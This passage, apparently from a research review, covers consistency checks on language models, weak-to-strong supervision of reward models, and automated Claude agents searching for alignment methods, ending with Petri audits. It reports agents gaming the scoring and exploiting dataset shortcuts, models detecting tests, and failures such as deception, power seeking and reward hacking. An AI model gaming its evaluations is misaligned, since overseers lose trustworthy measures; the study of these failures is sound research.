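Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, the engine Lichess uses to produce its puzzle solutions. These contradictions probably matter little for the puzzles, which each have one clear solution. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in which Stockfish became much more consistent as it searched deeper. For each position, there was a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared.

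Language models are much less consistent than engines. Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180°, using only pairs that Stockfish evaluated nearly equally. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. Averaging over only the pairs that received two ordinary scores would have hidden most of these failures, because one model gave two such scores for only 32 of the 500 pairs.

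On four other tests, such as swapping the colours or describing the position in words, the more consistent models were generally also more accurate.

### Why consistency doesn't prove correctness

Fluri and colleagues write each rule in the form "if *P* holds for the inputs, then *Q* holds for the true answers". For a forced move, *P* is that the second position follows from the first by the only legal move, and *Q* is that the two positions have equal value. If *P* holds but a model's answers violate *Q*, at least one answer must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

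Satisfying *Q* doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, because wrong answers can satisfy it too. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all four chess tests. A more capable model could consistently misjudge some kind of position, and the tests would not detect the error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many errors consistency checks miss when one model checks another. They gave pairs of models statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite, "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both contradicts itself, but one that accepts the first and rejects the second is wrong without being inconsistent.

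Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of statements and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true one. The contradiction reveals those six shared errors without an answer key, but the other four look the same as pairs that both models judged correctly.

In tests of 15 open models, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed the rest because the models' answers were consistent. The check is also less useful for a model that has learned to answer opposite statements consistently, because it misses almost all of that model's remaining errors. A developer who trained a model to pass consistency tests could therefore remove the contradictions that reveal errors without removing the errors.

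### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasting, where nobody knows the right answer yet. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 should give a 90% chance that they won't. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. The predicted number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest shouldn't fall from one year to the next. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen together.

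The team scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the other checks. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complicated checks may keep finding errors as models improve. But the checks use different scales. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. On the question-and-opposite test, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2.

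Randomness explains only a small part of the failures. When the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, about 6% of the tests showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

The legal tests gave more varied results. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. Few people would defend that pattern, even if they disagree about who should get bail. The low rate is only weak evidence of good judgement, because each case had so few facts that the model could apply a simple rule consistently. A model that denied everyone bail would also have passed the test.

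In the other legal test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. When the team reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. As with the genetic algorithm in chess, the failure rate depended on how hard the testers searched for failures.

Two of the researchers and several colleagues later developed a better way to score forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat probabilities as betting prices and calculate how much a trader could be sure to win from them. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. For a question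 and its opposite, with forecasts *p* and *q*, the score is:

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is 0 when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, but the second pair is a worse contradiction because it gives the same event either a 1% or an 11% chance.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using questions that had since been resolved. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method. A check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set of questions. The question-and-opposite check correlated with error at 0.60 or higher on one set but negatively on the other. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models tend to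 be both more consistent and more accurate.

Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit together better on one check made them more consistent on that check, but not reliably on others, and did not make them more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a more successful approach, in which the forecaster's reasoning was examined when reconciling conflicting forecasts. Both consistency and accuracy improved. The reasoning may help because it gives some indication of which forecast to trust, which the numbers alone don't.

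In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested newer models, most scored very highly on two checks of outcomes within a single event, such as whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent with each other. Keeping answers to separate questions consistent is harder, so models may still have the failures Paleka and colleagues found.

### Recovering a move from its explanation

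A model's reasoning can help an overseer only if it is related to the model's answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) checks whether an answer follows from the reasoning before it, on tasks with no single right answer. On a chess puzzle, researchers can also check whether the answer is correct.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. She removed the explicit moves from each explanation, then asked a second model, the reader, to guess the chosen move from the position and the remaining text. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, the reader should often be able to identify the move.

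When GPT-4.1-mini was also the reader, the reader's guess matched the model's own move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation. It matched the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time, because GPT-4.1-mini had solved only 7% to 9.5% of the puzzles and so most of its explanations were for wrong moves.

The first figure probably overstates how much the explanations convey, because GPT-4.1-mini was reading its own explanations and might have picked the same move again from the position alone. Other models reading the explanations recovered the chosen move far less often. Llama 3.3 did so about 7% to 8% of the time and Qwen3 about 6% to 10%.

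Parfenova ran further tests with these two readers on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each reader's first guess matched the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

| What the reader saw | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without the moves | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

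Both readers did well when the explanation named the move. With the moves removed, they did so little better than with the position alone that the difference could be chance. The readers often failed to return a usable move, which counted as a wrong guess. The pattern is the same if those cases are excluded, with Llama scoring 9% with the position only, 17% with the moves removed and 78% with the full explanation.

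It is difficult to remove the moves from explanations without leaving hints. In a sample of 60 explanations, 57% still mentioned pawn promotion, which can reveal the move in an endgame. A stricter version removed such hints, but it might also have removed legitimate reasons for the move.

### Plausible, matching and correct

Parfenova argues that people often confuse three properties of an explanation:

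- It can sound plausible, with the right chess vocabulary and a sensible plan.
- It can match the chosen move, so that a reader could tell which move it is meant to justify.
- It can support the correct move over the alternatives.

In one of her examples, GPT-4.1-mini moved a piece from e5 to e6, but the solution was a move from d5 to e4. The reader correctly worked out the model's move from the explanation, so the explanation matched the move even though the move was wrong.

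When an explanation used familiar chess terms, the reader recovered the chosen move more often, but the move was not consistently more likely to be correct. In pawn endings, the reader recovered the move from 55% of explanations that mentioned an idea typical of such endings, such as promotion, and from 26% of the others. The move was correct 14% of the time with such language and 11% without it. In rook endings, the reader recovered the move 52% of the time with such language and 40% without it, but the move was correct only 9% of the time with it, compared with 14% without it. These are only associations, but they give no reason to trust a move more because its explanation sounds plausible.

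Plausible explanations can also support different moves. *Three-Body Alignment* (Chua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an endgame position in which a grandmaster, a commentator using an engine and a language model each recommended a different knight move and gave reasons for it.

A plausible explanation of the wrong position can even make a model's move rankings worse. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5, rank every legal move in the 50 puzzles. Given only the position, it placed the correct move in its top three 42% of the time, but this fell to 26% after it read a brief explanation from a different puzzle. When the mismatched explanations included calculations, the rate fell from 40% to 22%. This sensitivity to irrelevant text is a concern for any method that has one model judge another's reasoning.

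The six models Parfenova compared were weak chess players. Each averaged under 10% correct, and even the best two produced a legal move only about half the time. Some models now solve most easy puzzles, and their explanations might contain more useful information. Recoverability is also only an indirect sign of *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision. A model could choose a move for one reason and then invent a justification precise enough for anyone to recover the move. A faithful explanation could fail the test if it was too general to distinguish two similar moves.

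### A strong player that explains its moves

A model that plays well removes one of these limits. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes such a model, QUEEN, built at Princeton. It has four billion parameters and combines a version of Leela, which can play chess but can't write, with a small language model that knew little about chess.

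The team first taught the language model to read Leela's internal representation of the board by answering questions about it, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained it on several thousand explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, the model went through seven rounds of improving its own explanations:

1. The model proposes three promising moves and analyses the position after each.
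2. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of which move is best and why the others are worse.
3. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's original one, and the team discards the explanation if the new line is worse.
4. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated rating was 2071, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 2201. Each estimate comes from only 32 games against chess engines, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences between the models are large.

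Bhaskar and colleagues then evaluated the explanations in two ways. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, they used Stockfish to check the recommended move and the full line of play the model predicted would follow. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the written explanations from 1 to 5, with Stockfish's best lines as a reference. The grade for concepts measures whether the text correctly describes the position's patterns and plans.

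| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 | 4.99 |

QUEEN found the best moves but had the lowest concept grade of the three. A grade of 3 means that the explanation is generally right but contains serious errors about patterns, and a 2 means that most of its claims about patterns are wrong. The team suspects that such errors survive when the analyses are combined, since Stockfish checks only the moves. In a published sample explanation, QUEEN recommends a reasonable queen move but states that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

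The grades call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the models it graded, and it gave its own explanations the highest marks for concepts and fluency. The evaluation also had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether chess players would learn anything from the explanations or notice their errors.

Bhaskar and colleagues also considered whether QUEEN might copy Leela's preferred move and add a justification afterwards. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This is evidence against exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also disagree often when several moves are nearly equal. A more direct test would be to change the reasoning in QUEEN's explanation before it names a move and check whether the move changes too.

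## From preference benchmarks to a production model

For every assistant they train, developers need to judge which of two chat responses is more helpful, because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model to predict people's preferences. They can't settle this with an answer key or a chess engine. Reward modelling was the third task in the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, after the language benchmarks and chess, and it had the worst results.

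### Reward models trained on weak labels

The data came from the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item has a conversation that ends with a user's message, two possible responses, and a record of which one a human labeller preferred. That record is the ground truth. The model reads each response separately and gives it a score. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

P(second response is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁))

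Scores of 1.2 and 2.0 give a probability of 69%. As on the language benchmarks, the weak supervisor's probabilities became the student's labels.

Students still beat their supervisors, but they usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. On the 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

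The researchers measured only how often the reward model picked the preferred response, and did not train an assistant with it. Training tends to push an assistant toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so a reward model can be fairly accurate on ordinary responses and still work poorly for training. The researchers listed this as a question for later research.

### Finetuning on the responses alone

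Burns and colleagues suspected that students did badly because their internal representations did not make the quality of a response prominent enough. Earlier research had shown that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive. So before the student saw any weak labels, the team trained it to predict the text of all the conversations and responses in the comparison data, including the responses people had ranked worst, but without the preferences.

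This step, *generative finetuning*, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also helped models trained on people's real preferences, so the team gave the strong ceiling the same extra training to keep the comparison fair. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from them what good answers look like, even without the preferences. Collecting responses only from weaker models would remove this problem, but the team left that for later.

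PGR reached about 30% to 40%, roughly level with the other two tasks, when the team also used the ground truth to choose when to stop training. Without that help, which isn't available in a real task, a typical PGR would be about 20% to 30%.

### Why preferences are harder

Burns and colleagues did not know why reward modelling did so much worse than the language benchmarks. Random disagreement in the test data about which response is better can't explain a low PGR, even though it makes some of the "correct" answers arbitrary. If the recorded preference is wrong at random in 25% of comparisons, a model that is really right 60% of the time will match the record in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of cases. Models that are right 75% and 90% of the time will match it in 62.5% and 70%. The PGR is (62.5 − 55) / (70 − 55) = 0.5, the same as without the noise. The noise halves the gap between the lowest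 and highest accuracies, which makes the PGR less precise but not lower on average.

Systematic preferences are a better explanation. Pretraining can teach a student which gas plants take in, but not how long one company's labellers like answers to be. A model trained on the real preferences learns such habits, which raises the ceiling, while a student with a poor supervisor has little chance to. Later results suggest that preferences vary in this way. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items that called for differing preferences rather than a single shared one. The best model chose the right response from several candidates only 49.27% of the time.

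The gain from generative finetuning suggests that poor representations were also part of the problem. The training also differed from that on the language benchmarks, with one pass through the data instead of two and no early stopping, and nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed.

### Safety, toxicity and legal questions

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, objected that weak-to-strong research had relied on simple classification rather than tasks that matter for alignment. Their own models were very small. On the safety and legal tasks, the smallest GPT-2 supervised the next size up.

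In the safety task, the models had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. Ye and colleagues then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. The student improved to 0.754, but the supervisors' combined score improved more, to 0.731, so the PGR fell slightly. A developer would care about the student's score and should therefore prefer the version with combined votes.

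For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text, and an automatic tool rated how offensive the continuation was. The average rating was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. By the usual formula, the PGR is (0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200), or 0.63. The paper gives it as 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

The legal task was to decide whether an extract from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Students again beat their supervisors, so the effect does appear on these subjects. But two of the three tasks are still classification with an answer key, and in a published safety example, both the supervisor and the student failed to recognize a harmful request and answered it.

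*Generalizing Trust*, presented at a 2025 workshop, tested whether properties such as fairness, robustness and privacy also transfer from a weak model to a strong one. Fairness and robustness transferred much better when the researchers regularized both models, but privacy showed no sign of transferring. A strong model with a good PGR on accuracy may therefore still lack other properties its developers want.

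### Preference data since 2023

Newer studies use public preference data, and some of their PGRs are far higher than 10%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on six datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Naive finetuning had a PGR of 32% on one dataset and between 56% and 146% on the others.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Both models had already been through assistant training, so they probably knew a good deal about what people prefer, and the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were only about two to five points. The raw scores are more informative here than PGR, which a small gap can inflate. For a pair of Qwen models, one gap was about 0.08 points, and the student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%.

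The study's own method, ANCHOR, tries to stop weak labels from distorting what the student learned in pretraining. A frozen copy of the student reads the same responses, and the training loss includes a penalty for every difference between the two models' activations:

L = (loss on weak labels) + λ × (average squared difference in activations)

The weight λ sets how strongly the student stays near its starting point. For a Llama student trained on one helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback, and tested on another from Anthropic, the lead over its supervisor grew from 0.60 points with naive finetuning to 4.41. But a Qwen student trained on a third dataset, HelpSteer3, stayed 2.61 points below its supervisor on the Anthropic data, and changing λ did not close the gap. The datasets differ in their questions, response styles and labellers, so it is unclear which difference causes the shortfall.

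*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes a preference test in which the supervisors trained on helpfulness comparisons but labelled harmlessness comparisons. Its method uses several supervisors. The student trains first on items where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. In most of the study's tests, the most accurate supervisor received the most weight, although the student received no ground-truth labels. On the preference test, the method did 33% better than the best alternative, with GPT-4o judging the responses.

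In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained the assistant itself rather than a reward model. A very small model learned from 30% of the human comparisons and labelled the rest. The strong model then trained on those labels by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses comparisons to adjust an assistant without a separate reward model. Each comparison was weighted by the small model's confidence. If the small model gives its preferred response a probability *p*, the weight is 2*p* − 1, so a comparison it is 95% sure of has a weight of 0.9 and an even guess has a weight of 0.

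The table shows how often, on average over three datasets, an independent reward model scored the trained assistant's response higher than the same assistant's response before DPO. All versions were trained on the same comparisons.

| Supervisor and student | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million and 13 billion parameters | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
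| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion and 14 billion | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

On one of these datasets, HH-RLHF, the small models' labels matched the human labels only about 63% to 64% of the time. In the 2023 experiments, filtering by confidence helped only when labels were about this inaccurate, so the benefit may disappear with more accurate supervisors.

It is surprising that such labels could match or beat human ones. Human preferences are noisy, and a model trained on many of them may smooth out some of the noise. If so, the performance reached by training on human labels is not an upper limit. But each result comes from a single run, and no people judged the responses. The assistants also had different starting points, because each had learned before DPO to imitate the responses its labeller preferred. An assistant with human labels may therefore have started out better and had less room to improve.

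### Nine Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The team chose them because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. Each of the three tasks required a choice between two answers. Some of the test data came from the same source as the training data, and the rest came from a less familiar source.

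| Task | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat response is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data: naive finetuning, training only on confident weak labels, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

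Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data. Each had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days and 800 cumulative hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents did best with limited direction. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and according to Anthropic, their best PGR was almost three times the human result instead of about four times. They also did worse when the team prescribed each step of the research.

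The comparison with the researchers is somewhat uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would work about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect a fit to those particular questions, and measuring how much would require new data.

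### How one of the new methods works

The agents' methods varied widely. One method trained the student first on the comparisons its supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another, which reached 0.93, adjusted the student to prefer the same response regardless of the order in which the two appeared.

A method with a PGR of 0.78 is designed to find and correct wrong weak labels before the student trains on them. The agents called it EM Posterior, after expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique for estimating unobserved quantities, in this case which response is actually better.

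1. The untrained strong model chooses between responses A and B. It does so with several differently worded prompts and with the responses in both orders, which might give six opinions per comparison.
2. A program records how confident the supervisor was, which way the strong model leans on average, how much its six opinions vary, and whether they agree with the weak label.
3. From these records, the program estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of comparison. It chooses the error rates that make the whole set of weak labels most probable, so it needs no correct answers.
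4. It combines the strong model's opinion with the weak label by Bayes' rule. The result is a new soft label, the *posterior*.
5. The student trains on the new labels. Its predictions then replace the untrained model's opinions, and the program estimates the error rates and labels again. This happens twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. On comparisons like this one, the supervisor picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is

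(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.21 / 0.39 = 0.54

The weak label favoured B, but the corrected one narrowly favours A. If the supervisor were more reliable, with those rates at 90% and 10%, the probability of A would fall to 0.21 and the label would stay B. If the supervisor picked B half the time whichever response was better, its choice would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.7.

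EM Posterior can rely on the supervisor's labels for some comparisons and override them for others, whereas the confidence loss gives the strong model's predictions the same weight on every item. EM Posterior corrects the labels using the strong model's predictions, so those predictions must be useful before any training.

### Transfer to mathematics and code

The 0.97 result already included chat comparisons from unfamiliar sources, so the agents' best method had passed a modest test of transfer. For a harder test, the team applied two of the ideas found on chat data to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove any part of a method.

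The best idea worked on both mathematics and code. Its PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. The other idea had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

The team ran the agents' main search only on the chat data because the other two tasks contained shortcuts, patterns that reveal the correct labels without help from the supervisor. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. If six of ten attempted solutions to a problem reach the same correct answer, an agent can mark those six as correct and the other four as wrong, and score 100% on that problem without using the weak labels. In code, the solutions came from several language models. An agent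 worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and identified which groups were mostly correct.

Methods based on these patterns also did well on unfamiliar test data, which researchers normally expect to expose such tricks. Such data exposes a trick only if the trick stops working there, and these probably kept working because the new data changed the problems but not how the solutions were collected. For example, the most common answer is still a good guess on an AIME problem if the models that wrote the solutions usually solve it, and a better programmer is still right more often on harder problems.

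The team had tried to prevent this. In the code data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not indicate whether a solution was correct. But none of them foresaw the shortcuts the agents found. The agents also gamed the scoring in other ways, and the team disqualified the entries it caught.

Such a shortcut can raise PGR to nearly 1 without teaching researchers anything about weak supervision. Taking the most common answer is reasonable for problems with a single numerical answer, but it can't be used for advice or a research plan, where no two responses are the same. The shortcuts probably don't explain the scores of 0.94 and 0.47, since the methods behind them came from the chat data and the team kept them fixed. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets at once and that researchers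 then test the results on new ones.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The best version the team tried raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The production test used EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, rather than the method that had reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production. The technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM Posterior and describes it only as one of the top performers. The 0.97 method, which also worked on mathematics and code, has no production result, so nobody knows whether it would have done better.

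The 0.5 points are also not a PGR, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.78 without scores for the supervisor and the ceiling.

Wen and colleagues blame the method's starting point, because the base model's preferences between A and B on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. If the strong model in the earlier example gave A a 50% chance, the new probability of A would be 0.15 / 0.45, or 0.33, and the label would stay B. When the supervisor is right more than half the time, a strong model that gives both answers equal probability can't reverse the supervisor's label, so the student trains on a softened version of the original weak labels.

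The team suspects that Sonnet 4's base model had more knowledge than this test elicited. They asked it only for a single letter, and didn't try letting it reason before choosing or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each response. Their explanation is plausible because the idea that failed on code also depended on the strong model's judgments before training, but it remains untested.

The model, the data and the training system all changed between the small experiment and this one, so any of them could be responsible. Running EM Posterior on Sonnet 4 with the public chat data, and on the small Qwen models with the production data, would separate the effect of the model from that of the data. Wen and colleagues also suspect, more generally, that the agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with.

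Anthropic hopes that better methods of weak supervision could eventually help train agents for research tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a project. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that researchers would have to predict whether a method will carry over to such tasks, and that people's judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong. In the production test, researchers could at least check the results against recorded preferences, and they found that the method had added little or nothing. Partly because of such concerns, the follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave its agents problems that existing benchmarks can score.

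## From safety benchmarks to open-ended audits

In the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents searched for training methods that make small models less prone to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers then tested the best methods in open-ended conversations, which lets them compare gains on scored benchmarks with changes in less constrained behaviour.

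For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, and trained a target model of two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes per method. A separate program scored the result. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

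### Choosing the benchmarks

The team used benchmarks in three roles:

- The agents tried to raise the target model's score on three to five *hill-climbing* benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks these were, but never saw the test questions.
- A *held-out* benchmark, hidden from the agents, tested whether the improvement carried over to new material.
- MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, served as a check on general capability. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered one of these scores.

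The held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the others in a new scenario, domain or task format.

| Failure | What the model does | What is new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | False assumptions, repeated over several turns |
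| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against a text |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it processes | Acting as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Different text-adventure games |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | Games in which points conflict with ethics |
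| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under another regulation, the GDPR |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions from SciQ |

### Two forms of lying

Failures with the same name can have different mechanisms, as the paper illustrates with deception. A model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but say otherwise when a user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear. Another may lie because someone has instructed it to. A fix for lying under pressure may not stop a model from lying on instruction, and a benchmark for one can miss the other.

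The agents' best method for reducing deception asks Gemma-2-2B a question neutrally, records the answer, and trains the model to give the same answer under pressure. It also uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model has to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything. Neither technique directly teaches the model to refuse an order to lie.

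The team's hill-climbing and held-out benchmarks for deception both test for lying under pressure or for some incentive. A good held-out score is therefore evidence that the model resists such pressure in new situations, but it provides little evidence about whether the model lies when instructed to.

### The share of headroom closed

The study measures improvement by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covers:

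headroom closed = (trained score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 closes 0.30/0.60, or 50%, of its headroom. This measure uses a perfect score as its ceiling, which the model may be unable to reach even with ideal training. PGR uses a different ceiling, so closing 40% of the headroom is not equivalent to a PGR of 0.4.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each hill-climbing benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 20% of the headroom on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 50%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. A method that closes none of the headroom on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

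### How a Petri audit works

For the open-ended test, the team used Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic, it has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An audit has three steps:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short instruction describing the behaviour to look for.
2. An *auditor* model invents a situation and holds a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. It plays the user and simulates any tools the target uses.
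3. A *judge* model reads the conversation and grades the target's behaviour.

In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The seeds included instructions to invent new situations instead of reusing known templates. Conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and the judge graded the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10 (worst). For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete, usable help with something harmful scored 8 to 10.

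These conversations have no answer key. A Petri score is one model's judgement of a situation that another model created, and either model can affect the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors extra material for testing coding agents. When the auditors could read transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving them only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase. Giving them a real codebase to inspire realistic scenarios lowered the score in one pair from 4.8 to 1.3.

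The target models were the same throughout, so a low score may mean only that the auditor failed to create a situation that brings out the behaviour. The extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. The three judges in that study agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

The target may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of behavioural evaluations, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

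Comparisons between models are more reliable than single scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites a finding by Petri's developers that absolute scores are unstable across mixes of seeds, while relative scores remain informative. The August study compared each trained model with its untrained version, using the same seed, auditor and judge, so an overly harsh judge would affect both models' scores. But the agents, auditor and judge were all Claude models, and they may overlook the same problems.

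### Results for the ten failures

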